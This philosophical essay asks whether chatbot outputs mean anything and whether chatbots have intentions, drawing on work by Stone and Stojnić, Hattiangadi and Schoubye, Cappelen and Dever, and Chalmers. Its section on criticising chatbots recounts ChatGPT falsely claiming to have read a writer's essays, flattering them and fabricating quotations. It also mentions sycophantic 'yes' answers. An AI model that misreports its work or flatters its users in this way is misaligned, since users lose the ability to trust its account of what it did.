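On this view, every word is like "boot", because some possible community uses it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, which speakers do not have to think about, because a child can talk perfectly well without having the concept of a convention. Sita has such an intention if her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

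The fourth step is open to doubt because the history of the words, rather than anything in the speaker's mind, could settle the conventions. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means something else in infinitely many possible languages, but nobody wrote a chatbot's training text in any of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker must at least implicitly intend to go along with earlier use, but this is the claim their opponents deny.

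The examples also suggest a weaker conclusion, which is that an ambiguous sentence may have no single definite meaning if nothing selects one. Such a sentence is still very different from meaningless marks. On either reading of "bat", Sita's sentence implies that something is stuck in the window, which is enough for someone to go and look.

### Ersatz meaning

If chatbots' output means nothing, it is surprising that people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare this output to an ant's trail that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". Someone could read the trail as English by pretending that a competent speaker had produced it, while readily agreeing that the trail itself has no meaning. They call the meaning that readers supply through such pretence "ersatz meaning".

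Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly. The chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The user takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false, and so she can learn something true. Yet they hold that if she had taken "bat" to mean sports equipment, she would not have misunderstood the answer, because the chatbot had no intention for her to get wrong.

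This makes it hard to explain how anyone can misread a chatbot. Suppose a German visitor to London asks about a train, and the chatbot outputs that it leaves at "half seven". In Britain this means half past seven, but the corresponding German phrase means half past six, so she arrives an hour early. She seems to have misread the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that she chose the wrong pretence, because a competent speaker of British English would have meant half past seven. But then British usage, not the reader, determines which pretence is right. Ersatz meaning would be very close to public meaning, at least for unambiguous sentences. The remaining dispute is whether the words really have this meaning or readers only treat them as if they did.

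### What slips show

Stone and Stojnić look for cases in which people's words mean something they did not intend. The speaker who said "rats" instead of "cats" in the sentence about the family Felidae did not intend to use the word "rats". If a word needed such an intention to have its ordinary meaning, her sentence would be meaningless, but it seems plainly false.

Psychologists' models of speech production help explain such slips. A speaker begins with a message she wants to express. A concept in the message activates an entry in her mental store of words, but some activation spreads to related entries. The concept of a dog, for example, also activates "cat" and "bone". Normally the right entry becomes the most active, and further processes work out its grammatical form and sounds. Sometimes a related entry becomes the most active instead, and she says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket".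 If the error occurs later, when the sounds are put in order, she may say "fig beet" instead of "big feet". Her intention does not fully control this process, just as intending to pick up the racket does not guarantee that she picks it up rather than the bat.

In earlier work, Stojnić used these models to explain which word a speaker has uttered. It depends on which stored entry the speaker's production process selected, regardless of what she intended. Two people's entries are for the same word if their histories lead back to the same coining. "Racket" for the sports equipment leads back through the names of French games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. On this account, Kripke's aardvark has a new name that only looks and sounds like the emperor's. Stone and Stojnić point out that "Napoleon lost the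 battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" cannot be about both the emperor and the aardvark.

This account also explains Sita's mistake about the bat. She presumably selected the word for the animal because she believed there was one in the window, so her sentence was false. The example doesn't show that her intention gave "bat" its meaning, because she selected the word she intended. In the slip, the selected word differs from the intended one, and the sentence gets its meaning from the selected word.

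Stone and Stojnić add a case that is weaker evidence. Dr. X accidentally sends the nurse a text meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse carries out a medical test and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to say that the nurse was under an illusion of meaning. But the doctor did have a communicative intention, which was to remind his child about a test at school. A defender of the intention requirement can say that the message meant what the doctor intended and that the nurse reasonably misunderstood it, just as Sita's listeners misunderstood her.

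All of these speakers have some intentions. The woman who says "rats" intends to speak English and to say something about an animal. Similarly, someone who plays the wrong card in bridge has still played it, because she was playing bridge, but it doesn't follow that a card that falls from a shelf onto the table is a move in the game. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore require only a general intention to speak a language, not an intention to say each word. The woman who says "rats" would meet this weaker requirement, but a chatbot without any intentions would not.

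But they would have to give up much of their own argument. A general intention to speak English does not determine whether "bat" means the animal or the equipment, which is why they insisted on specific intentions. If a word can keep its meaning when the specific intention fails, something else determines the meaning. The general intention would only make the speaker's words English, and the history of those words might do that equally well.

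Sleep talking is a closer test of whether words need a speaker's intention to have meaning. If a sleeping woman mutters "The house is on fire", she presumably does not intend to inform anyone of anything, or even to speak English. Many people would still report that she said the house was on fire, and add that it wasn't. But she learned her words through years of intentional conversation, so someone who thinks meaning depends on intention can say that her muttering gets its meaning from those conversations. Every human case has this limitation, because every human speaker has intentions at other times.

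So slips alone cannot show that words have meaning when their producer has no intentions. Stone and Stojnić also need to show that selection and history give human words their meaning, and that chatbots have counterparts of both. As evidence, they cite experiments in which language models distinguish the senses of a word, though they concede that it is hard to tell which item a model has selected. If the experiments are a good guide, a model that outputs "racket" does so through a process that selects one word over the other because of how people have used them, and no such process produces the ants' tracks.

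Stone and Stojnić also compare a chatbot with a chess program. The program does not intentionally follow the rules of chess, but we are entitled to treat its outputs as moves because its designers made it calculate moves that fit the rules. This comparison is better than the card that fell from the shelf, and it leaves a role for human intentions, since there would be no chess moves if people had never played chess. Stone and Stojnić do not think chatbots take part in linguistic conventions, which on the standard view requires intentional coordination. In their view, people maintain the conventions, and a chatbot's output has meaning if the chatbot's design makes that output fit them.

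This is compatible with Grice's suggestion that the general meaning of words depends on what people intend. It conflicts only with the stronger claim that whoever or whatever produces a sentence must have intentions of its own. The slip and the chess program give good reason to doubt that claim, though neither refutes it.

### Thatcher, Reagan and the rules for pronouns

Even if words get their meaning in this way, we still need to explain what settles whom a pronoun stands for. Stone and Stojnić argue that conventions settle this, not the speaker's intentions, even in conversation between people. One of their examples is "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him." "Him" stands for Phil if the second half describes the result of the tickling, and for Stanley if it draws a parallel between what Phil did and what Liz did, because "Stanley" and "him" are then the matching objects of the two halves.

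Stone and Stojnić challenge the idea that intentions explain this too. On that explanation, a speaker who wants to compare two things that happened to Stanley will naturally mean Stanley by "him". Their counterexample comes from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this sentence odd and think the speaker used "her" by mistake for Reagan, the object of the first half.

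If listeners were simply working out what the speaker probably intended, they would easily take "her" to mean Thatcher, since she is the only woman mentioned and it makes sense that Bush would worship her. Yet this reading is hard to get even if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that when a sentence draws a parallel, a rule of English links the pronoun to the expression in the same grammatical position. If the parallel were only a clue to the speaker's intention, listeners would disregard it once she explained what she meant. Stressing "her" makes the sentence acceptable, but they argue that it then no longer draws the same parallel.

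The example shows that an intention is not always enough to make a pronoun stand for someone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, because they hold that conventions limit what a speaker can mean. It is harder to show that no intention is needed. In the sentence about Phil and Stanley, the rules determine who "him" stands for only once it is settled whether the second half describes a result or draws a parallel. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence as ambiguous between two structures, each of which determines who "him" stands for, but something still has to determine which structure the speaker used.

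They could say that a human speaker's production process selects a structure in much the same way as it selects a word. For a chatbot, they would have to find a counterpart to this process. The research they cite on the internal workings of language models concerns the senses of words and the grammatical patterns in which words occur. For the connections between sentences, they rely mainly on the coherence of chatbots' output.

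The conversation can often help settle who a pronoun refers to. Suppose a user has told a chatbot that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, and the chatbot then outputs the two sentences about Sita and Maya. The second sentence plausibly explains the first, so "she" stands for Sita. If the sentences appear without context, Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right that there is no fact about who was wearing the glasses. That gap in the sentences' meaning would not affect the answer about Madrid.

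### Criticising what a chatbot outputs

Stone and Stojnić also argue that we cannot properly criticise chatbots unless we accept that their output is meaningful. Their example is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to mention in a letter to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were best, it answered that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called it "stunning" without having retrieved it.

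Guinzburg became suspicious and asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her work. It said it was reading every word. As proof, it mentioned a line about Madonna and quoted a phrase about Instagram, but she had written neither. When she objected, it apologised and said it could usually read articles on the website Medium but had been unable to open another piece. This was also misleading, because it had not read her Medium articles.

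We would naturally call the answer about reading false, the praise flattery and the quotations fabricated. According to Stone and Stojnić, all three criticisms assume that the output has content. An answer must have a meaning to be false, and a quotation is fabricated only if the text presents it as coming from somewhere. Developers make the same assumption when they say they want a chatbot to be honest.

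Someone who thinks ChatGPT's output is meaningless can still describe what went wrong, for instance by saying that it produced strings that English readers tend to interpret as false claims about what it had read. Stone and Stojnić find such descriptions cumbersome, and worry that people who get used to them might conclude that the meaning of human speech also depends only on how the audience interprets it.

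The argument from criticism does not refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They can say that ChatGPT's answer was false if we pretend that a competent speaker produced it, and that the answer did real harm because Guinzburg believed it. This description is cumbersome, but it may still be the accurate one, just as it is accurate to say that the earth turns even though we usually say that the sun rises.

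It does show that critics need a standard that nobody can change afterwards to suit themselves. Suppose a developer defended the answer by saying that in its chatbot's output, "reading" an essay just means receiving a link to it. Guinzburg could fairly object that the word doesn't mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can support her objection only if English usage determines the right pretence, as it did for the train at half seven.

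Stone and Stojnić also consider what developers would have to do if pronouns needed intentions that chatbots lack. ChatGPT explained that it had not mentioned references to Madonna or Instagram "because I never saw them". Developers might make it repeat the whole phrase instead of using "them". The new sentence would be longer and just as misleading, so distinguishing pronouns from full phrases in this way would not help anyone improve the system.

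The output can be meaningful without being good, or even harmless. ChatGPT also offered to write part of the letter, although Guinzburg had not asked it to. Stone and Stojnić regard such offers as a way to keep users engaged, and they would object to extravagant flattery even if it were true.

### Uttering words and saying something

Koch's argument that chatbots' words can refer appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, which also published a reply. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch's conclusion but thinks there is a simpler route to it. He uses the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between three things that people do with words:

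- In a phatic act, someone utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", knowing that it consists of a noun and a verb but not what they mean.
- In a locutionary act, someone utters words and also knows what they mean. Green would perform one if he knew that the sentence means that the dog barks. An actor can do this on stage.
- In an illocutionary act, someone also commits himself to what he says, for example by asserting that the dog barks.

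Green argues that in a phatic act the words already have their ordinary meaning. If a person says "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, one can still report that he said it, and the sentence can still be true. Dust that settled on a floor in the shape of the same sentence would not be words, because grammar did not influence how it settled. Since grammar does influence what language models output, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning. He leaves open whether they can do more than this.

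On this view, a chatbot's words can have meaning even though it has no communicative intentions, because a phatic act does not require the speaker to communicate anything. Green's argument also covers more words than Koch's, including "and", "all" and "must", which nobody introduced by pointing at something and naming it.

But sensitivity to grammar cannot be enough to give words a meaning. An engineer could invent a grammar, use it to generate millions of strings that nobody has ever used to communicate, and train a model on them. The model's output would be sensitive to the grammar but would mean nothing. Nor does sensitivity to grammar seem necessary. The tourist in Budapest may have no idea which parts of her Hungarian sentence are nouns, yet most people would say that the sentence is about hot water. Her sentence, unlike the engineer's strings, comes from people who speak the language.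 Like Koch's argument, Green's therefore needs to include the history of the words.

Green's use of Austin is also open to question. Austin's definition, which Green quotes, requires a speaker to utter words "conforming to and as conforming to a certain grammar". A critic could say that a language model's output conforms to English grammar, but that the model does not produce it *as* conforming, since this would require some grasp of the grammar as a standard. Green's own test is less demanding. He could show his sensitivity to Swahili grammar by agreeing that the sentence would still be grammatical with another verb in place of "anabweka". A chatbot can easily pass this test, but passing it probably does not show everything Austin had in mind.

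### The low bar for words and the demand on agents

In 2026, Matthew Stone and Stojnić set much lower requirements for meaningful words than Stone, DeVault and their colleagues had set for dialogue systems in 2006. The earlier group required a system to be committed to reconciling its beliefs with what others told it. Stone and Stojnić require no such commitment. A system that retrieved passages of human text and mechanically paraphrased them would meet their standard.

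The two papers need not conflict, because they answer different questions. DeVault and colleagues asked what a system must do to mean something by a word. Stone and Stojnić ask what a word in a system's output means, and they explicitly deny that producing meaningful sentences is enough for a chatbot to mean what it says.

The 2006 paper already relied on this distinction without stating it. DeVault and colleagues denied that COREF meant square, but strongly suspected that it was "understood and wrong" when it called the red rectangle a square. COREF could be wrong in this way only if "square" in its output meant square. Both verdicts make sense if the word had its public meaning but COREF did not mean square by it.

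The papers may still disagree about how people borrow a word's meaning from other speakers. According to DeVault and colleagues, someone can borrow the meaning of "elm" only from a speaker who meant elm by it. Suppose a girl first comes across the word in a chatbot's answer, then asks a botanist to show her an elm and accepts what the botanist tells her about the tree. If the chatbot means nothing by its words, she has still not borrowed the meaning from anyone, but it would be strange to say that her question was not about elms. DeVault and colleagues could avoid this result by letting her borrow the word's public meaning, which a chatbot could pass on without meaning anything by the word. The chatbot's words would have this public meaning because of the people who wrote its training text.

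## Whether a chatbot has intentions, and who its speaker would be

A chatbot could pass on the public meaning of "elm" without itself meaning anything by the word. To mean something in Grice's sense, it would need a communicative intention. To mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain, for example, it would have to intend the user to believe this and rely on her recognising that intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, like the one Sita has when her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". Such an intention requires implicit beliefs about what words mean, which they describe as internal representations that match the words and what they stand for. This description does not exclude machines, but they argue that chatbots fail to meet even this lower standard.

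### Tokens and the two senses of "bat"

Their argument starts with tokens, which often don't match words. They hold that a language model therefore loses even the information about which pieces of text have meaning. But people have a similar problem with speech, which has no reliable gaps between words. Stone and Stojnić point out that the same sounds can mean "I want a racket" or, from someone setting up a game of pool, "I want to rack it". Listeners use context and learned patterns to work out which words they are hearing. A model may likewise recover units of meaning that the tokens do not mark.

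Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection that "bat" has a single vector overlooks how the attention mechanism adjusts that vector to the context. Each token in the context has a key, which the mechanism uses to judge how relevant that token is, and a value, which it passes on if it is relevant. In simplified form,

new vector = old vector + sum of (attention weight × value).

Suppose a vector has just two numbers, the first for animals and the second for sport, and "bat" starts as (1, 1). For the sentence "In the cave we saw a bat", the mechanism might give "cave" a weight of 0.5. If the value of "cave" is (2, 0), this adds (1, 0), and the vector for "bat" becomes (2, 1). For "At the cricket match he broke a bat", if "cricket" has a weight of 0.5 and a value of (0, 2), the vector for "bat" becomes (1, 2) instead. The numbers are invented, and real vectors have far more dimensions, few of which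 are so simple to interpret. But the example shows how the same entry in the model's vocabulary can have different representations in different contexts.

In most chatbots, a token's vector can draw only on earlier text. If "A bat is stuck in the window" comes with no earlier text, the vector for "bat" has no context to separate the two senses, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection has some force. The objection is much weaker in their other example, where a user asks whether any mammals can fly, because her question comes before the answer and gives the model plenty of information about which kind of bat is relevant.

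They also worry, more generally, that engineers use the same kind of model to process images, brain scans and proteins, and that nothing in the vectors labels them as language. But a single nerve signal isn't labelled as sight or sound either. Whether a brain state is about bats presumably depends on where its signals come from and what the brain does with them, and we would have to ask the same about a chatbot's vectors.

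A program that sorts articles about animals from articles about cricket can also distinguish the two senses, without intending to tell anyone anything. The contextual vectors remove an objection to the claim that chatbots have intentions, but they provide little evidence for it.

### Training to predict and planning a rhyme

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a language model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens, because that is what developers train it to do. But a training objective does not determine which mechanisms the training produces. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet someone who asks for soup isn't trying to have children. A system can similarly acquire mechanisms that serve its training objective without aiming at that objective.

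They compare a model with Sita, who is asked how to get from the New York neighbourhood of Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the question, remembers which train goes there, and wants to give a sincere answer. A model, they say, only calculates which tokens are likely to come next and has no memories of the route to consult. But knowledge of the subway would also help a system predict the next token in a set of directions, so the fact that a model calculates probabilities doesn't show that it lacks such knowledge. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to find out.

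Research on rhyme provides more direct evidence about planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that internal activity associated with "rabbit" was present before the model had produced any of that line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity associated with "green", it wrote one that led up to "green".

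The model had therefore represented a possible last word in advance, and that representation influenced the words before it. This is strong evidence against the idea that a system trained to predict the next token can only look one token ahead. It also resembles a person choosing words for a purpose. But the purpose here was to reach a particular word, and the experiment does not show that the model aimed to please a reader or to make her believe anything about rabbits.

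Some systems store their plans as readable text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a memory of ordinary sentences. It applies the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for beliefs and desires, two of which are that they can match or fail to match the world and that they have causal effects. A sentence in an agent's memory seems to meet both. Suppose a travel agent program stores the sentence "Ask whether she can walk far before suggesting a hotel", and in its next message asks the user whether she can walk far. The stored sentence helps explain the question, much as a person's plan would.

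Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the stored sentence is the output of a language model and so has no meaning. This reply fails if the history of the sentence's words gives it a public meaning, but the sentence might still be only a note that the program follows, as a cook can follow a recipe without sharing its author's intentions. To decide whether the plan is the system's own, we would need to know how it fits with the rest of the system's behavior, for instance whether the system drops the plan once the user has mentioned her bad knee.

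### Scores and commitments

The random choice of tokens creates another difficulty. Sita can answer the question about trains in many ways that all say the same thing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the tokens a model chooses from need not all lead to the same answer, so chance can change what the model says as well as how it says it. We could test this by asking a chatbot the same question a hundred times. If it always named Madrid but varied the wording, chance would affect only the expression. If it gave several birthplaces for an obscure mathematician, it would be hard to claim that each answer expressed a settled intention. The objection may therefore hold for only some questions.

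Stone and Stojnić start from the reward model, which scores texts. Nothing guarantees that the model will consistently prefer texts that convey one proposition to texts that convey another. They imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it is P. A sycophantic chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right, and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It would prefer the word "yes", regardless of the rest of the sentence.

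But a system that scores texts can still favour a particular content. If raters prefer answers that name Madrid, however they are worded, training will push the model towards many different texts that say the same thing. Developers also normally use the reward model only during training, so what guides the finished model depends on the mechanisms that training has produced. Stone and Stojnić are right that the scores do not guarantee that the model aims to convey any particular proposition, but this does not show that it lacks such an aim.

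Stone and Stojnić's argument from commitment is stronger. Many philosophers distinguish an intention from a preference by its effect on later decisions. Someone who intends to catch the eight o'clock train stops comparing it with the bus, sets an alarm and turns down an invitation to breakfast. Stone and Stojnić see no clear sign of such commitment in chatbots, which are trained to choose whichever output is likely to score best.

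In a 2023 paper on role play, Shanahan and colleagues described a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object. If she makes it generate that last answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. So the chatbot had not settled on an object at the start, even though it had said so.

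Some chatbots may still have commitments. Many newer systems write out intermediate steps before they answer. If such a system wrote "piano" in its notes, and its software kept them throughout the game, its later answers could depend on that choice. The planned rhyme also shows that a model can settle on something, at least for the length of a line. Stone and Stojnić reply that extra notes and instructions may make a system more coherent without making it better at recognising what the user needs to know.

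That reply bears on Grice's requirement about how a speaker relates to her audience, which is the hardest for a chatbot to meet. The raters whose preferences shape a reward model are not the person reading the answer. Stone and Stojnić add that researchers disagree about whether chatbots track people's beliefs or merely respond to superficial cues in the text. Even a chatbot that tracked beliefs would also have to rely on the user to recognise its aim. The evidence about rhymes and stored plans has little bearing on whether a chatbot relates to its audience in this way.

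A critic of Grice might respond that this condition is too strict even for people. A woman who calls "Fire!" may not care whether her neighbours recognise her intention, as long as they leave the building. If we drop the condition, a chatbot that aimed to inform its user might mean what it says. But we would then need another way to distinguish telling someone something from leaving a handkerchief for a detective to find.

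### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that all these arguments start in the wrong place. They want to begin with what anyone can observe: we ask ChatGPT a question, and it understands and answers. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They leave consciousness aside. For the question about the capital of Spain, their argument runs roughly as follows:

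1. Claude answers the question.
2. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, and speech acts are actions.
3. Anything that performs actions has intentions that guide them.
4. Therefore, Claude has intentions.

Similar steps lead from correct answers to knowledge, and from knowledge to belief. Cappelen and Dever treat answering a question as evidence of these states, not as the same thing as having them. In the same way, we might suspect Jones of murder if we found him standing over a body with a knife. An innocent man could stand there, but that possibility alone doesn't clear Jones. Similarly, they argue, an imaginary machine that talks without understanding does not show that Claude lacks understanding.

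Everything then depends on the first step, which Cappelen and Dever support by arguing that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. We rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinking being, or a person for an object, and they would put our reliability well above 99%. They do not see ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' own words into questions, as a serious counterexample, since a vice-president who did not know he was typing to it lost patience after four of its sentences.

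However, this record comes almost entirely from a time when only people could hold a long, sensible conversation. Someone who detected only fluent conversation would then have been right as often as someone who detected minds. People could tell ELIZA was a program because its conversation soon broke down. A system trained on human conversation may keep conversing sensibly whether or not it has a mind.

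Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we recognise people by their familiar outward form and only infer that they have minds. They reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But a novelist can decide that a talking cloud has a mind, so our willingness to accept this doesn't show that we can accurately tell what has a mind. The billions of conversations people have had with chatbots don't settle the matter either, because people could all be making the same mistake, just as a straight stick in water looks bent to everyone.

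One might accept that Claude answers questions but deny that it has intentions. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) similarly argues that talking with a chatbot is real rather than simulated conversation, without assuming that the chatbot has subjective intentionality. Cappelen and Dever would object that we infer students' knowledge from their exam answers, and that refusing to do the same for Claude is special pleading. But we already make such exceptions. Stone and Stojnić note that we say a medical test "found" something without supposing that it was looking. Someone who doubts that Claude's answers are actions can point to differences in how it produces them, such as the lack of a chosen object when it plays twenty questions.

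Another possibility, proposed by Mallory (2023) in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, is that our dealings with chatbots are make-believe. Cappelen and Dever reply that people who say Claude answered them do not think they are pretending, and do not have the freedom that pretence allows. Children who use sticks as swords can decide whether a broken stick is a broken sword, but users never decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about films. These are good objections to the claim that users are pretending, but they do not show that users are right to attribute intentions to chatbots, because people can sincerely attribute intentions to something that has none.

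Stone and Stojnić mainly object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one. *Going Whole Hog* does explain how a chatbot could acquire an aim. A heart has the aim of pumping blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so, and a juicer has its aim because someone designed it. During training, weight settings that score well likewise carry over into the next version of the model, while those that score badly gradually disappear. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT aims at the truth because most people who wrote its training text were trying to say something true.

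The same training history could equally have given the chatbot other aims. Training first rewards text that resembles what people write, then text that raters like, and either kind can be false. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who thinks language models' output is meaningful but its norm is plausibility rather than truth. They reply that people also make things up and still aim at the truth.

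Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about truth, having a general aim is not the same as intending to tell this user something now. A heart, for example, has an aim but does not intend anything. Cappelen and Dever can answer that we attribute intentions to people without knowing what an intention is in the brain, so we should not demand more for ChatGPT. This is a fair point, but with people we have much more evidence than conversation. We know what intentions are like in our own case, and other people resemble us in their bodies, upbringing and needs.

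### Intentions as explanations of conduct

Interpretationists answer Stone and Stojnić's question differently. They hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour, even if the intention is not a separate object inside the system. Suppose a user asks a chatbot where to send a letter to the Spanish government, then which airport is nearest, and finally whether Barcelona would do instead. Someone who assumes that the chatbot takes Madrid to be the capital and aims to help the user can predict the outline of all three replies. The model's weights also determine how likely each reply is, but no human could predict the replies by reading a list of them.

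Critics often object that this makes it too easy to have intentions, because we can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Interpretationists can reply that the thermostat's "desire" adds nothing to the simple description of its switch, while the chatbot's behaviour has no comparably simple description. They can also accept that the attribution may fail. If a small change in wording made the chatbot direct the letter to Barcelona, the assumption that it took Madrid to be the capital would explain much less.

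Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems we talk to as at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. The term lets people discuss what a chatbot will do without first settling whether it has a mind. For an interpretationist, a sufficiently stable quasi-intention may simply be an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny this, because they require internal representations with the right content. Behaviour alone might not reveal whether a system has them.

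To interpret a chatbot, we also need to identify the speaker we are interpreting. If we attributed all the replies that a popular chatbot gives in one day to a single speaker, that speaker would affirm and deny almost everything. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes the related point that sentences beginning "the AI thinks" or "the AI intends" presuppose that "the AI" refers to something unified enough to think or intend.

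### One model, two answers

Suppose a company uses the same language model in two study programs. It instructs the model to act as a literature tutor in the first, and as someone who believes that the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays in the second. A student in each program asks who wrote *Hamlet*. The tutor outputs "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*", and the Oxfordian outputs "It is false that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*". On the ordinary view of who wrote the plays, the first output is true and the second is false, regardless of who or what the speaker is, but it is harder to say who, if anyone, meant them.

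| Possible speaker | What happened | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | One speaker affirmed and denied the same sentence | The weights do not register what happens in either conversation |
| The running conversation | Two speakers disagreed | One conversation can contain several roles |
| The character | A tutor and an Oxfordian disagreed | A character may exist only in a story |

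A person could also tell two students opposite things. A barrister might argue both sides of a question in a training exercise, and her wish to teach would explain both speeches. The weights have at most a general tendency to follow instructions, which explains why there were two answers but does not give them an opinion about *Hamlet* to express. They also do not change when a student says she has already read the play.

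Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Different machines may process successive messages in that conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart and keeps its contents from page to page even though computers around the world may help to run it. Chalmers also draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, whose characters each have one body and brain but separate memories for work and home.

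On this view, the two students spoke to different interlocutors, neither of which contradicted itself. The comparison with a shopping cart answers the objection that nothing persists through the conversation, but it does not show that what persists has intentions, since a cart only stores a list. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience.

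A further problem arises if the second student writes, "Stop playing the part. Who really wrote *Hamlet*?" The chatbot will probably answer that Shakespeare did. If the conversation is the speaker, it has either changed its mind or been pretending. Pretending seems more accurate, and would explain why the earlier denial, like the actor's line about poisoning the king, was not a lie.

Shanahan and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots generally. They suggest that we can see a chatbot as playing a single character or as maintaining many possible characters at once. Elsewhere, Shanahan discusses future systems with bodies that might also play a distribution of characters at once. The game of twenty questions fits the second description, because several players, each with a different object in mind, would have given the same answers so far.

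Cappelen and Dever object that role play requires a great deal of psychology. An actor has to know what her character would say and intend to say it. If Claude merely plays someone who answers questions, we have replaced a simple intention to answer with a more complicated intention to act the part. The objection is good if "role play" means what it does for a human actor. Shanahan and colleagues could reply that the model produces a character's pattern of speech without anyone acting. But then the comparison to acting no longer explains in what sense the Oxfordian's denial was a pretence and the tutor's answer was not, since both came about in the same way.

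Perhaps the characters are the speakers. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss whether such characters could have beliefs, desires and intentions in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They report that Jonathan Birch denies this, partly because several language models may help simulate a character in one conversation, which leaves no single lasting mind to identify with the character. Keeling and Street argue that the opposite view is plausible, treating characters and their minds as real patterns that belong to the conversation rather than to the model. Similarly, a wave can cross a lake although no drop of water travels all the way with it.

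This explains the disagreement most simply, since the tutor holds that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and the Oxfordian denies it. But it has an awkward consequence for the word "I", which normally stands for the speaker. When ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg "I am actually reading them", the character in the conversation was an attentive reader of essays, and the sentence could be true in a story about that character. Guinzburg, however, wanted to know whether the system she was using had opened her essays, and it had not. Her complaint makes sense only if "I" stood for something that could succeed or fail in retrieving a real document.

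"I" more plausibly stood for the system running her conversation than for the character or the weights, which she shared with millions of other users. That system could receive her links, open them or fail to, and use her objections in its next reply. This would settle whether the sentence was true even if the system had no communicative intentions. The running conversation is also the most plausible place to look for such intentions, because plans and corrections can have a lasting effect there, though usually only until the conversation ends. If the second student opened a new conversation to complain about the answer on *Hamlet*, she would be talking to an interlocutor that had never given it.

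## Being answerable for what is said

A human tutor who gives a student a false answer is still answerable for it the next day. The student can ask why he said it and, if he had no good reason, demand an apology or stop trusting him. Some philosophers think an utterance is an assertion because of this relation between speaker and hearer rather than an intention in the speaker's mind.

Robert Brandom developed an account of this kind in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He holds that to assert something is to undertake a commitment, a social status that people have because others treat them as having it. Someone who asserts "Madrid is the capital of Spain" commits herself to whatever follows from it, for instance that Barcelona is not the capital, and must defend the claim if anyone challenges it. On this view, what she means by the sentence depends on what she must answer for when she uses it.

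Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, uses the German joke that the city of Bielefeld does not exist as an example. If Anna asserts this to Ben, he gains the right to repeat it and can send anyone who asks him for proof to Anna. Schlangen adds that Anna has made a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences for her, which might range from her friends' annoyance to a loss of status or even of freedom.

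This makes it easier in one respect for a machine to mean something, since nobody has to find an intention inside it. But people must be able to hold the machine to what it says, which may be harder.

### The rules behind "There is a tiger"

Schlangen had applied ideas of this kind to language technology in 2022. Suppose someone looks past you and says "There is a tiger". You would normally suppose that she said it because there was one. But perhaps she saw only Tibby, Schlangen's oversized tabby cat. Then she said it because she believed there was a tiger, and she believed this because she had misperceived Tibby. To understand her, you have to reason backwards from her words to her belief, and from her belief to what is probably behind you. Schlangen describes the connections you rely on as rules:

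1. **From seeing to believing.** If you see something that looks like this (he inserts a picture of a tiger), you ought to believe that there is a tiger.
2. **From believing to believing.** Anyone who believes this also ought to believe that the thing is alive, that it is a mammal and that it has four legs.
3. **From believing to saying.** If you believe that there is a tiger and want to inform someone of it in English, you ought to say "There is a tiger".

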